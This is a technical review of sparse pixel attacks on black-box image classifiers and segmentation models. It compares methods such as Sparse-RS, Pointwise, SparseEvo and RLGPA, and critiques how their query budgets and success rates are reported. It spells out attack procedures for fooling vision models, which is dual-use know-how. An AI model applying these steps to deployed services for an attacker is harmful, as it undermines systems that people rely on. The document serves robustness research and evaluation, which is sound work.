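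(The caption for the CIFAR-10 results reverses the two goals, to judge by how much harder targeted attacks are.)

SA-MOO and the adapted Sparse-RS have almost the same success rates. SA-MOO changes fewer pixels, but this advantage may not come from sharing information between solutions. Williams and Li found that removing the exchange of pixels made no difference to performance, so the performance came from the random swaps. They had also tuned the size of SA-MOO's swaps on this kind of CIFAR-10 attack, while the adapted Sparse-RS kept its original settings. Those settings suit an attack that stops at the first success and gains nothing from a smaller change.

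The reported L2 norms are probably squared. For targeted attacks on the CIFAR-10 network, the mean is 11.9 with 18.4 changed pixels, but moving every channel of 18.4 pixels by the full range would give only 7.4. If the norms are squared, they can still be used to rank the attacks but aren't comparable with L2 norms from other papers.

SA-MOO always uses its full query budget, so these results also can't show whether it finds its first successful attack faster than Sparse-RS. An attacker who doesn't care how the image looks would have little reason to prefer SA-MOO.

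### Reinforcement learning and rearranged pixels

*Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2025) describes RFPAR, an attack that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions tend to work. RFPAR first appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. It uses REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that samples actions and makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Each action changes pixels, and the reward depends on how the model's output responds. A learned policy could in principle apply what it learned in one part of an image to another, which isn't possible with a record of individual pixels like the one in BruSLeAttack.

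The "remember and forget pixel attack" has two phases. In the remember phase, it trains its policy and stores the best altered image so far. In the forget phase, it resets the policy and starts again from that image, because what the policy had learned may no longer suit the altered image. This resembles restarting a local search, except that the attack doesn't return to the original image.

The main argument for RFPAR was that earlier query-based pixel attacks often relied on patches and on chance, although scattered pixels work better. If so, part of its advantage over a patch attack would come from scattering pixels rather than from learning. Comparing it with Sparse-RS or BruSLeAttack at the same k is a fairer test of the learning, since those attacks can also scatter pixels. RFPAR also extends pixel attacks to object detectors, where the aim is to make the model miss objects. The conference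 slides by Song, Ko and Jung (2024), *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Attacks*, list images of up to 1920 by 1200 pixels among its applications.

*Pixle* (2022) takes its new colours from the image itself by rearranging a small number of pixels. Any image it produces with at most k changed pixels is also a valid result for an ordinary sparse attack, but the reverse isn't true. In a photograph of a pale sky, for example, Sparse-RS can add a black or bright red speck, while a rearranging attack can only use pale colours. Swapping two pixels counts as two of the k changes.

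Pixle uses only colours already in the image, which can make its changes less conspicuous but doesn't help the search learn which pixels matter. A high success rate would show that a classifier is fragile even without extreme colours. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because the classifier may be robust or the image may have too little variation in colour.

### STROKE: thin rectangles instead of pixels

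*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) searches over thin rectangles, or strokes, that look like scratches or marks on the image. Each stroke has a position, angle, length, width and colour. In untargeted attacks, the strokes are 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide.

The attack first adds strokes one at a time, each time trying 25 random ones and keeping the one that lowers the probability of the original class most. Once the strokes cover enough of the image, it refines them by removing one stroke, trying 25 replacements and accepting those that improve the result. Like Sparse-RS, it can therefore undo a bad early choice, but it keeps no record of the strokes it rejected.

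With a nominal limit of 1% of the image, the attacker may cover about 500 pixels, or roughly 21 strokes. Gupta and colleagues compare STROKE with Patch-RS, the square-patch version of Sparse-RS, and with IMPACT, a 2025 attack that evolves irregular patches made of several pieces. The table gives untargeted success rates within 10,000 queries, with the mean number of queries in brackets.

| Network | STROKE | IMPACT | Patch-RS |
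|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.8% (1,469) | 90.0% (1,518) | 88.2% (1,990) |
| VGG-16 | 100% (231) | 94.6% (1,310) | 92.4% (1,562) |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.8% (1,106) | 88.4% (1,652) | 86.2% (2,175) |

STROKE probably outperforms Patch-RS in large part because it can spread 21 marks across the picture, while Patch-RS must put all its pixels in one square. Removing the shape constraint seems to help even more. On both a VGG and a ResNet-50, Sparse-RS with 150 scattered pixels needed fewer queries on average than STROKE with over three times as many pixels, although the two attacks were tested on different images and different VGG variants.

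More irregular patches also sometimes helped. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 at 2% coverage, IMPACT succeeded on 57.8% of images and STROKE on 43.0%. On the transformer, STROKE's untargeted success rate fell slightly, from 95.8% to 95.2%, when the allowed area doubled. A larger area can't make the best possible attack worse, so the difference must come from the settings or from chance.

STROKE's area limit is also looser than a sparsity budget. STROKE switches to refinement when the average coverage over a batch of images reaches the threshold, so an individual image can exceed it. The difference between an average and a per-image limit can be large in another kind of attack, in which a trained network produces the changes. In *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Song and Jung (2026) found that one such attack, GPG, had a mean success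 rate of about 21% over ten target models when its changes covered 11.7% of pixels on average. The rate was 8% when they counted only images with at most 10% of their pixels changed. The effect on STROKE may be much smaller, but its results at "1%" don't guarantee that every image stayed within 1%.

### Reruns by other researchers

Gupta and colleagues reran two of the rival attacks on the same hardware, for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 at 2% coverage. Patch-RS succeeded on 92.4% of images with a mean of 1,557 queries, IMPACT on 95.8% with 839, and STROKE on 98.4% with 796. STROKE used only about 5% fewer queries than IMPACT, but it took 0.22 seconds per image, compared with 22.53 for IMPACT and 0.77 for Patch-RS. The large time saving over IMPACT comes from faster computation between queries, which would matter little to an attacker who pays for each query.

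BruSLeAttack has become a standard baseline. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence that randomises a model's scores, ran it with the original settings on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with budgets of 10 and 30 pixels, and on 200 ImageNet images with budgets of 100 and 300. *GreedyPixel* also used it as its sparse baseline. The first paper compares defences and the second compares BruSLeAttack with a new attack, so neither tests its lead over Sparse-RS, and the evidence for that lead still comes from Vo and colleagues' own experiments.

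## When only the label is visible

A label-only attacker can't tell how close a failed attempt came to changing the label, so a search like Sparse-RS has nothing to guide it until the label changes. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an image that the model already gets wrong, which may differ from the original in every pixel, and restore original pixels for as long as the label stays wrong. Each query shows whether the chosen pixels can be restored. The attacker has a valid adversarial image at every stage, so they can stop at any time. These are minimum-norm attacks, since the number of changed pixels falls as the search goes on.

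### The Pointwise attack

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, introduced the Pointwise attack to test their own generative classifier of handwritten digits. They wanted an attack that keeps the number of changed pixels low and that gradient masking can't affect. It works like this:

1. Add salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the model gets the image wrong.
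2. Restore one changed pixel to its original value and query the model.
3. If the label is still wrong, leave the pixel restored. If the label is right again, undo the step.
4. Go through all the changed pixels in this way, and repeat until no pixel can be restored.

In the six-pixel toy example, suppose the noise has turned every pixel white, which gives a margin of −1.0. The attacker sees only whether the label is wrong, not the margins in the table below.

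| Query | Pixel restored | Margin | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −0.5 | wrong | keep |
| 2 | F | 0.5 | right | undo |
| 3 | C | −1.5 | wrong | keep |
| 4 | E | −1.5 | wrong | keep |
| 5 | B | 1.5 | right | undo |
| 6 | D | 0.5 | right | undo |
| 7 | F | −0.5 | wrong | keep |
| 8 | B | 2.5 | right | undo |
| 9 | D | 1.5 | right | undo |

The second pass begins at query 7. The attack can now restore F because C, which had been working against the attack, is no longer white. A third pass would only repeat queries 8 and 9, so the attack ends with only B and D changed.

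The result isn't always the smallest possible set. Suppose an image has a margin of 2.5, and changing pixel P lowers the margin by 3, while changing Q, R or S lowers it by 1 each. Changing P alone would be enough to make the label wrong. But if all four are changed and the attack restores P first, the label stays wrong, and restoring any of the other three would then make it correct again. The attack ends with three changed pixels instead of one.

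### The cost of one pass

An untargeted attack that starts from salt-and-pepper noise has to test only the pixels that the noise changed. A targeted attack needs far more queries. Noise is very unlikely to produce one particular class, so the attacker starts from a photograph of the target class, in which nearly every pixel differs from the original image. At one pixel per query, a single pass over a 224 by 224 image takes about 50,000 queries.

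*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) tests an even slower version. It restores one colour channel of one pixel at a time, so a pass takes up to 150,528 queries. In targeted tests on ImageNet, half of the images still had at least 99.75% of their pixels changed after 20,000 queries.

That figure makes the search look less effective than it was. In 20,000 queries, the attack can restore 13.3% of the channel values, but a pixel counts as restored only when all three of its channels are. If the attack picks channels at random, it fully restores 0.133³, or 0.24%, of the pixels, which is almost exactly what Vo and colleagues measured. So nearly every query must have restored a channel. Restoring a whole pixel with each query would have reduced the share of changed pixels to about 60%, which is still far too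 high for a sparse attack.

### Restoring pixels in groups

An obvious way to save queries is to restore several pixels at once. Suppose an attack has changed 16 pixels and only the sixth is essential, meaning that restoring it would make the label correct again. Testing the pixels one at a time takes 16 queries. If they are tested in groups of four, three queries are enough to restore the 12 pixels in the first, third and fourth groups.

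The group with pixels 5 to 8 fails because pixel 6 is essential. Pixels 5, 7 and 8 are useless, but they have to stay changed for now because the label doesn't show which of the four caused the failure. Testing them singly takes another four queries, for a total of eight. If each group had contained one essential pixel, all four group tests would have failed and the attack would have needed 20 queries, more than testing every pixel singly from the start.

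In general, let q be the share of changed pixels that are essential. If these are scattered at random, a group of g pixels contains none of them with a probability of about (1 − q)^g, so a query restores on average

$$g\,(1-q)^g$$

pixels. This is highest when g is about 1/q. If one pixel in 100 is essential, groups of 100 restore about 37 pixels per query. Once one in ten is essential, a group of 100 would succeed only about once in 38,000 tries, and groups of ten are best, at 3.5 pixels per query. The ideal group therefore shrinks during an attack, as useless pixels go back and essential ones make up more of the remainder.

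Vo and colleagues tried various fixed sizes for the groups of channel values in the Pointwise attack, using 100 pairs, each with an ImageNet image and a target class. The table gives the average share of pixels still changed.

| Group size | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 99% | 94% | 81% | 35% |
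| 32 | 99% | 71% | 54% | 50% | 42% |
| 128 | 84% | 74% | 67% | 61% | 52% |

The largest groups progressed fastest at first and then slowed down, as the formula predicts, while groups of eight were best at 20,000 queries. An attack that started with large groups and gradually reduced them should beat all four, but Vo and colleagues didn't include one in this test.

### SparseEvo: a population of masks

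Their own attack, SparseEvo, searches for a mask, as their later BruSLeAttack does. In both, the mask has a 1 for every changed pixel and a 0 for every other one, but SparseEvo takes the changed pixels' colours from the starting image instead of a random synthetic one.

The attack keeps a population of ten masks. To create each one, it starts with a mask that has a 1 wherever the two images differ and sets a few ones to 0, about 200 for an ImageNet photograph and four for a CIFAR-10 image. It draws again if the model no longer gives the wrong label. The search then repeats these steps:

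1. **Crossover.** Pick two masks at random, leaving out the best one. Build a child that takes each entry from one of them or the other with equal probability. Multiply the child by the best mask, so that a pixel stays changed only if both have a 1 there.
2. **Mutation.** Set a small fraction of the remaining ones to 0. For ImageNet, this is 0.4% in untargeted attacks and 0.1% in targeted ones.
3. **Fitness.** Query the resulting image. If the label is one the attacker wants, the fitness is the L2 distance to the original, and lower is better. Otherwise it is infinite:

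$$g(x')=\begin{cases}\|x-x'\|_2 & \text{if the label is still wrong in the way the attacker wants}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

4. **Survival.** If the new mask has a lower fitness value than the worst in the population, it replaces that one.

The crossover can help only at the beginning. Every new mask keeps some of the best mask's ones and adds none, so a successful candidate is closer to the original than the best mask was and becomes the new best. After nine successes, the population is a chain in which each mask has all the ones of the next. For example, if the best mask is {B, D}, two older masks might be {B, D, F} and {B, D, E, F}. Any mixture of those two contains B and D, so multiplying it by the best mask gives {B, D} again.

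From then on, the published algorithm restores a random fraction of the changed pixels and keeps the result if the label does not change. The paper's experiments are consistent with this, since population size made little difference to the results and a crossover that left out the best mask did worse. The choice of L2 distance hardly matters either, because restoring pixels lowers both the distance and the number of changed pixels.

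SparseEvo's advantage over Pointwise is therefore unlikely to come from evolution. SparseEvo restores whole pixels instead of single channels. Its groups also shrink as the number of changed pixels falls, from about 50 pixels at the start of a targeted ImageNet attack to two when 2,000 changed pixels remain. On the 100 pairs used for the grouped Pointwise attack, SparseEvo reduced the average share of changed pixels to 26% after 4,000 queries, 8% after 8,000 and 1% after 20,000.

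Vo and colleagues also adapted HopSkipJump, a label-only attack that normally changes the whole image slightly. After each step, they sorted the pixels by how much they had changed and used a binary search to find how many had to stay changed. On CIFAR-10, this left 94% of pixels changed after 20,000 queries, compared with 2.5% for SparseEvo. One reason is that every new step changes the whole image again. The paper also describes the procedure as keeping the pixels that differ least from the original. This seems backwards, and if the code does the same, it would have badly weakened the adapted attack.

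### Results for SparseEvo

The main experiments use a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The targeted tests paired each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with all nine wrong classes and each of 200 ImageNet images with five. The table gives the median number of changed pixels. I converted these from rounded percentages, so the ImageNet figures may be off by two or three pixels. PGD₀, the white-box attack, had no query limit.

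| Dataset and goal | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | PGD₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 200 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| | 500 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 984 | 32 | 72 |
| | 2,000 | 805 | 26 | 72 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 2,000 | 80 | 40 | 25 |
| | 5,000 | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 10,000 | 50,161 | 2,564 | 306 |
| | 20,000 | 50,051 | 381 | 306 |

Pointwise is competitive in untargeted attacks, needing only three more pixels on CIFAR-10. In targeted attacks it makes almost no progress, partly because of the channel problem. SparseEvo also needs a large query budget for targeted attacks on ImageNet. After 10,000 queries, its median image still had 5% of its pixels changed.

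SparseEvo comes close to PGD₀ and beats it on CIFAR-10, but PGD₀ is a modest benchmark. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) reran both attacks in *RLGPA*. In their targeted CIFAR-10 tests, PGD₀ needed a median of 16 pixels and SparseEvo needed 19. σ-zero, a newer gradient attack that they had extended to the targeted setting, needed four.

Vo and colleagues were also the first to run a label-only sparse attack on a vision transformer. The next table compares the transformer with the ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images and gives the share of attacks that succeeded within the stated number of pixels.

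| Goal and pixels | Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 100 | SparseEvo, 2,000 queries | 80% | 55% |
| | SparseEvo, 5,000 queries | 83% | 65% |
| | PGD₀ | 95% | 69% |
| Targeted, 1,003 | SparseEvo, 10,000 queries | 33.2% | 80% |
| | SparseEvo, 20,000 queries | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| | PGD₀ | 98% | 95.6% |

Neither architecture is consistently harder to attack. The transformer was harder to attack in the untargeted tests, but the targeted attack succeeded on it more than twice as often as on the ResNet with 10,000 queries, a difference that disappeared with 20,000.

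### The starting image sets the colours

A restoring attack can give a pixel only two colours, the original one and the one in the starting image. If both images are dark in the same corner, the pixels there can do little to help the attack, even though a bright speck might have been very effective. Because the attack can't choose other colours later, a poor starting image forces it to begin again from another one.

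For untargeted attacks, Vo and colleagues compared uniform, Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise as starting points and found that salt-and-pepper worked best. This is plausible because salt-and-pepper noise leaves most pixels untouched and gives the rest extreme colours, whereas Gaussian noise changes practically all pixels.

For targeted attacks, they started from a randomly chosen photograph of the target class that the model classified correctly. They didn't test how much the result depends on which photograph the attacker picks. In their illustrated example, changing 78 pixels makes the model classify a traffic light as a street sign, far fewer than the median of 2,564 pixels after 10,000 queries. The starting image may explain part of this difference, as may the original image and the pair of classes.

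When Zhou and colleagues reran SparseEvo, it did slightly better than the original in targeted attacks, which start from real photographs, with a median of 351 pixels instead of 381 on ImageNet. It did much worse in untargeted attacks, which start from noise, with 22 pixels instead of five on CIFAR-10 and about 115 instead of 40 on ImageNet. A different kind or amount of starting noise could cause this pattern, but so could other settings or a different trained copy of the network.

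### RLGPA: learning which group to try next

RLGPA, the attack that Zhou and colleagues built, uses reinforcement learning to decide how large the next groups should be and in which order to test them. Group sizes are a fraction of whatever is still changed: 0.4%, 0.2% or 0.1%. There are three ways to form and order the groups:

- "Primary" puts values with similar changes together and tries the smallest changes first.
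- "Safe" forms random groups and tries those with the largest average change first.
- "Memory" forms random groups and first tries those with the best record in earlier tests. A value that passes a test goes back to its original and leaves the search, so the remaining values have only failures on record. In effect, this rule tries the values with the fewest failures.

A small neural network picks one of seven combinations of group size and order. The attack then tests up to 32 groups and forms new groups from what is left. The network receives a reward for values restored and keeps what it has learned when the attack moves to the next image.

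Zhou and colleagues reported the success rates below, including those from their own run of SparseEvo. "Limit" is the largest share of the image that may stay changed.

| Network and goal | Limit | Queries | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, targeted | 1% | 10,000 | 20.0% | 45.5% |
| | 1% | 20,000 | 71.5% | 88.5% |
| | 0.5% | 20,000 | 29.0% | 75.5% |
| ViT, targeted | 0.5% | 20,000 | 15.5% | 73.0% |
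| ViT, untargeted | 0.5% | 2,000 | 74.0% | 51.5% |
| | 0.5% | 5,000 | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10), targeted | 5% | 1,000 | 90.0% | 24.0% |
| | 5% | 2,000 | 95.0% | 99.0% |

RLGPA beats SparseEvo with the larger query budgets and sometimes loses heavily with the smaller ones. But the two attacks measure the sparsity limit differently. RLGPA restores colour channels separately and counts each channel value, while SparseEvo restores whole pixels. A limit of 1% of the channel values therefore lets SparseEvo change 1% of the pixels and RLGPA up to 3%.

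This makes the size of the lead uncertain. In targeted attacks on the ResNet-50, RLGPA changed a median of about 512 channel values after 20,000 queries, which could belong to anywhere from 171 to 512 pixels. SparseEvo changed a median of 351 pixels. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, RLGPA ended with about 60 channel values, or 20 to 60 pixels, and the original SparseEvo experiments reached 40 pixels.

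The learned group sizes, which give the attack its name, contributed little. In targeted tests on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the full attack left a median of 24.5 changed channel values. The median was 25.5 with a fixed relative size and 26.5 with randomly chosen sizes, and neither difference was statistically significant. Forming new groups after each decision mattered far more, since the median rose to 128 when the groups stayed the same throughout.

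The network did learn something about the order. Zhou and colleagues froze it at various stages and tested it on 20 images it had not seen. The median was 165 changed values before any training and 23 after attacks on 40 other images. But a rule with no learning, which always uses "Memory" with medium-sized groups, reached a median of 25.5 on the 100 images and was statistically indistinguishable from the full attack. The rule would also suit an attacker with only one target image, because the network would have no earlier attacks to learn from. When the researchers reset the network before every image, the median was 122.5.

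Group size still has to be roughly right. On ImageNet, with the standard size of 0.2% as the middle option, the attack got down to changing 0.5% of the image after about 11,500 queries. With sizes five times as large, it was still changing 2% after 20,000 queries and never reached 0.5%, much like the large groups in the Pointwise test.

### Segmentation: one query, thousands of labels

A segmentation model gives every pixel a label, such as road, car or pedestrian. *SegPAR* describes a label-only sparse attack that tries to make as many of these labels wrong as possible while changing about 5% of the pixels and using 1,000 queries.

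To use Pointwise and SparseEvo as baselines, the researchers had to redefine success as changing at least a set share of the labels. These attacks may restore a pixel only if the share still meets that threshold. SegPAR adds pixels instead of restoring them. It divides the image into the regions that the model first assigned to each class, then uses reinforcement learning to choose pixels and corner colours within each region. This stops the attack from using most of its queries on one large or easily fooled area.

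SegPAR's reward also differs from that of RFPAR, the attack it builds on. The researchers' label-only version of RFPAR rewarded every label that changed from one step to the next. Suppose a step makes ten correct labels wrong and ten wrong labels correct. The RFPAR reward counts 20 changes, although the number of wrong labels is the same. SegPAR's reward compares the labels with the model's first prediction, so it counts zero.

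Mean intersection over union (mean IoU) measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect score. The table shows results for two networks on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, with the share of changed pixels in brackets.

| Attack | PSPNet (convolutional) | SETR (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| Pointwise | 0.391 (5.78%) | 0.607 (9.14%) |
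| SparseEvo | 0.246 (4.50%) | 0.602 (5.71%) |
| RFPAR, label-only | 0.153 (4.61%) | 0.527 (4.53%) |
| SegPAR | 0.057 (3.53%) | 0.481 (3.89%) |

These are the developers' own results, on 100 images per dataset. They also ran Sparse-RS with the new reward, and it brought PSPNet down to 0.139 with 4.87% of the pixels, well below SparseEvo. On ADE20K, a dataset of more varied scenes, Sparse-RS came close to SegPAR, at 0.092 against 0.087, although it changed more pixels.

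A random search like Sparse-RS can work on segmentation without the model's scores because the attacker can use the share of wrong labels as a score. If a swap raises that share from 30% to 31%, the attacker knows that the swap helped. In a label-only attack on an ordinary classifier, the attacker gets one label per query and can't measure progress this way, so success in segmentation is little evidence of how hard such attacks are.

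### What losing the scores costs

Zhou and colleagues left score-based attacks out of their comparison because a query that returns scores reveals much more than one that returns only a label. That is a fair reason not to rank the attacks together, but the gap between them also shows how much worse attacks perform without scores. The SparseEvo and BruSLeAttack experiments let us estimate this gap for the same architectures, pixel limits and query budgets.

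| Network and goal | Pixels | Queries | SparseEvo (label only) | Sparse-RS (scores) | BruSLeAttack (scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 100 | 5,000 | 83% | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| ViT-B/16, untargeted | 100 | 5,000 | 65% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 500 | 10,000 | 20.0% | 94.3% | 97.7% |

The targeted figure for SparseEvo comes from Zhou and colleagues. The experiments used different images, so small differences mean little, but the targeted gap is far too large to be explained by the choice of images. With twice as many queries, SparseEvo reached 71.5%, close to the 69.3% that Sparse-RS reached after 4,000 queries. On this evidence, a targeted attacker without scores needs roughly five times as many queries as one with them.

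Not all of this is due to the missing scores. SparseEvo starts from an image in which nearly every pixel is changed and has to reduce that number, whereas Sparse-RS only has to succeed with a fixed number of changed pixels.

Seeing only the label makes an attack slightly less effective when queries are plentiful and images are small. In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests, which had no common query limit, the label-only attack Pointwise needed a median of only one pixel more than the score-based CornerSearch.

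## What a query budget measures

Attack papers usually report how many queries an attack uses per image. These numbers are hard to compare because the attacks read different model outputs and use their queries in different ways. The table lists six attacks, with their budgets for 224 by 224 ImageNet photographs. Where there are two figures, the first is for untargeted attacks and the second for targeted ones.

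| Attack | Output needed | Fixed or growing cost | Typical budget | Can it stop early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocSearchAdv | True class's probability and the top label | 5,017 for the first round, then up to about 600 a round | No query limit; 150 rounds allow 80,000 to 95,000 | Yes, after any round |
| CornerSearch | All class scores | 401,408 for single pixels, then one per combination | 601,408 / 451,408 | Yes, but it tries no combination until it has tested every pixel |
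| Sparse-RS | Top two scores; all scores if targeted | One per swap | 10,000 / 100,000 | Yes, at the first success |
| BruSLeAttack | Same as Sparse-RS | Ten to start, then one per mask | 5,000 / 10,000 | Yes, at the first success |
| Pointwise | Label | One per attempt to restore a pixel | 5,000 / 20,000 | At any time |
| SparseEvo | Label | At least ten to start, then one per mask | 5,000 / 20,000 | At any time |

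The budgets for CornerSearch and Sparse-RS come from Croce and colleagues, and those for Pointwise and SparseEvo come from Zhou and colleagues.

Giving CornerSearch the same budget as the other attacks would have been useless, because after 10,000 queries on an ImageNet photograph it has tested only 2.5% of the single-pixel changes and hasn't combined any. Croce and colleagues therefore gave it about 60 times as many queries. It still succeeded on fewer images than Sparse-RS, so the unequal budgets don't weaken their conclusion. The ratio of budgets depends heavily on image size. On CIFAR-10, where the images are much smaller, CornerSearch got about 18,000 queries, less than twice as many as Sparse-RS.

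The result of running out of queries also depends on the attack. If Sparse-RS runs out before it succeeds, the attacker has no misclassified image. Pointwise and SparseEvo always leave one, but it may have far too many changed pixels, so their success rate depends on how many changed pixels the researcher allows. In Zhou and colleagues' targeted tests on a ResNet-50, SparseEvo's success rate after 20,000 queries was 71.5% when up to 1% of the image could be changed, 29.0% at 0.5%, and 0.5% at 0.1%.

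### Counting the failures

Croce and colleagues ran Sparse-RS with ten random seeds against ResNet with k = 50. The mean was 686 queries over the images it broke and 1,187 over all the images it attacked. Both figures describe the same runs. With s for the success rate and B for the query budget, they are related by

$$\text{mean over all}=s\times\text{mean over successes}+(1-s)\,B$$

Here s is 94.6% and B is 10,000, so the successes contribute about 649 queries to the mean and the failures 540. The failures' contribution depends on the budget, which the researchers chose. If they had doubled it and the attack had broken no more images, the mean over all images would have risen to about 1,730, although the attack would have been no worse.

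Leaving out the failures causes a bigger problem, because it favors attacks that break only easy images. In the main test on the same network, Sparse-RS broke 94.6% of the images and PGD₀ with estimated gradients broke 38.0%. The published means imply about 670 queries per success for Sparse-RS and about 690 for PGD₀, which makes them look equally fast. With failures included, the means are 1,176 and 6,458. Croce and colleagues include failures in their main comparisons for this reason, but the query counts in their tests of different swap sizes cover only successes. This makes the largest swaps look more efficient than they are, because they failed more often and so left more of the hard images out of the average.

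Even a mean over all images can mislead if an attack stops without success before its budget runs out. TPA, which places textured patches by reinforcement learning, can stop early in this way. In targeted tests on VGG with a limit of 50,000 queries, TPA averaged 29,934 queries, while LOAP, a patch attack run with estimated gradients, averaged 44,134. But TPA succeeded on only 5.1% of images, compared with 23.9% for LOAP.

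Dividing all the queries spent by the number of successes avoids this. By this measure, TPA uses roughly 590,000 queries per successfully attacked image and LOAP uses 185,000. In the ResNet test, Sparse-RS uses about 1,240 and PGD₀ 17,000.

This measure suits an attacker who would be satisfied with any image and so wouldn't use the whole budget on a difficult one. On VGG with k = 150, Sparse-RS broke half of the images within 25 queries. An attacker who gave up on every image after 25 queries would use at most about 50 queries per success, compared with 171 for breaking them all. Someone who needs one particular photograph to be misclassified can't switch to an easier one.

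### Means, medians and curves

The mean number of queries is often far higher than the median because hard images use the whole budget. PGD₀ with estimated gradients had a median of 42 queries on VGG with k = 150 and a mean of 3,447. It failed on 31.9% of the images, which at 10,000 queries each contribute about 3,190 queries to the mean. The median would still have been 42 with a budget of a million, because it doesn't depend on how many queries the failed images use.

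The median query count is unstable when the success rate is near 50%. With k = 50, PGD₀ broke 186 of the 379 images that VGG had classified correctly, so its median was the full 10,000, but four more successes would have lowered it. An attack that breaks 51% of images can also have the same median as one that breaks 99%.

A curve of success against queries contains all of these figures. Let S(q) be the share of images broken within q queries. The right-hand end of the curve is the final success rate, and the median is where it crosses 50%. The mean over all images is the area above the curve:

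$$\text{mean over all}=\sum_{q=0}^{B-1}\bigl(1-S(q)\bigr)$$

This holds because every image still unbroken after q queries costs one more.

Very different curves can have the same area above them. With a budget of 10,000 queries, one attack might break every image at exactly the 5,000th query, while another breaks half of them at the first query and never breaks the rest. Both have a mean of about 5,000 queries if each failure counts as 10,000. With a budget of 100, only the second attack breaks any images, but with 10,000 the first breaks twice as many as the second.

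Curves also cross in real tests. In Zhou and colleagues' targeted CIFAR-10 tests, SparseEvo was far ahead of their own attack, RLGPA, after 1,000 queries and slightly behind after 2,000. Results at a single budget would not have shown the crossing. Label-only attacks also need a second curve that shows how many pixels remain changed after each query. Zhou and colleagues plot the median and quartiles of that number.

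### Queries left out of the count

Some published counts omit queries that an attacker would have to make. The black-box version of JSMA in the Sparse-RS experiments uses ten queries to estimate a gradient, changes the k most promising pixels and checks whether the label has flipped. Croce and colleagues didn't count the check, so a run counted as 10,000 queries can include 1,000 more. They also left the check out of the count in their malware test. The omission favours JSMA by at most 10%, which is too little to affect the ranking.

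The same paper has a larger discrepancy in its test of universal patches, where one patch has to push many different images into a chosen class. The main text gives a total budget of 100,000 queries, but according to the appendix this is the number of iterations, and each iteration sends 30 images to the classifier. That makes three million queries by the usual definition. The ranking of the attacks is unaffected if all of them were counted this way, but an attacker would need 30 times the stated number of queries. The attacker can then reuse the finished patch on new images without further queries.

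RLGPA's query count for a new image leaves out the queries its network used to learn from earlier images. The network needed attacks on about 40 images to become effective, which is 80,000 queries at the usual 2,000 per image. SparseEvo and Pointwise have no comparable preparation. For an attacker with thousands of images, the preparation adds few queries per image, but an attacker with only one would need all 80,000 for that image.

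A query count can also leave out the search for a starting image. RLGPA's count begins with one query that checks whether the starting image is misclassified. The published algorithm doesn't specify what happens if this check fails, so any earlier attempts to find a suitable image are probably not counted.

### More pixels, fewer queries

A query budget is also hard to interpret without the sparsity budget k. In the ten-seed test on ResNet, raising k from 50 to 150 reduced the mean over all images from 1,187 queries to 365. Part of this drop came from eliminating failures, since every attack succeeded at k = 150. Over successes alone, the mean fell from 686 to 365.

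The medians were almost inversely proportional to k, the number of pixels. On VGG they were 86, 43 and 26 for 50, 100 and 150 pixels, so k times the median stayed between 3,900 and 4,300. On ResNet it stayed between 7,350 and 8,300. These results cover only untargeted attacks on two ordinary networks, so they don't establish a general rule.

A minimum-norm attack instead uses extra queries to reduce the number of pixels it changes. In either case, an attack that needs 500 queries and changes 100 pixels isn't necessarily better than one that needs 2,000 queries and changes 50. Ranking them requires running both with the same number of changed pixels, k, or at several values of k.

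The budget can change how an attack searches, because Sparse-RS fits its schedule of shrinking swaps to the number of queries allowed. Stopping a 10,000-query run at query 1,000 is therefore not equivalent to running the attack with a budget of 1,000. With k = 150, the released program swaps seven pixels at a time at query 900 if the budget is 10,000, but only two if the budget is 1,000.

Plotting success rate against queries fairly for Sparse-RS requires a separate run for each budget, because its schedule depends on the budget. One long run is enough for BruSLeAttack, whose schedule doesn't.

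Restarts matter for the same reason. In a test on MNIST, Croce and colleagues gave CornerSearch 50,000 queries and Sparse-RS five runs of 10,000. Five short runs search differently from one long one, even with the same total. Each run starts with new random pixels and large swaps, which helps if the previous run got stuck but discards that run's progress.

### What the experiments assume about access

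In their survey *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker can see and do. Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely classes, but just one of the 164 attacks was designed for this setting. Many of the others don't query the target at all, and nearly all the rest use either every class's score or just the predicted label.

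Seeing only some of the class scores need not hurt an untargeted sparse attack much. Until the attack succeeds, the true class has the highest score, so the top two scores are enough to compute the margin. LocSearchAdv needs even less, because it uses only the top label and the true class's probability, as Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan pointed out.

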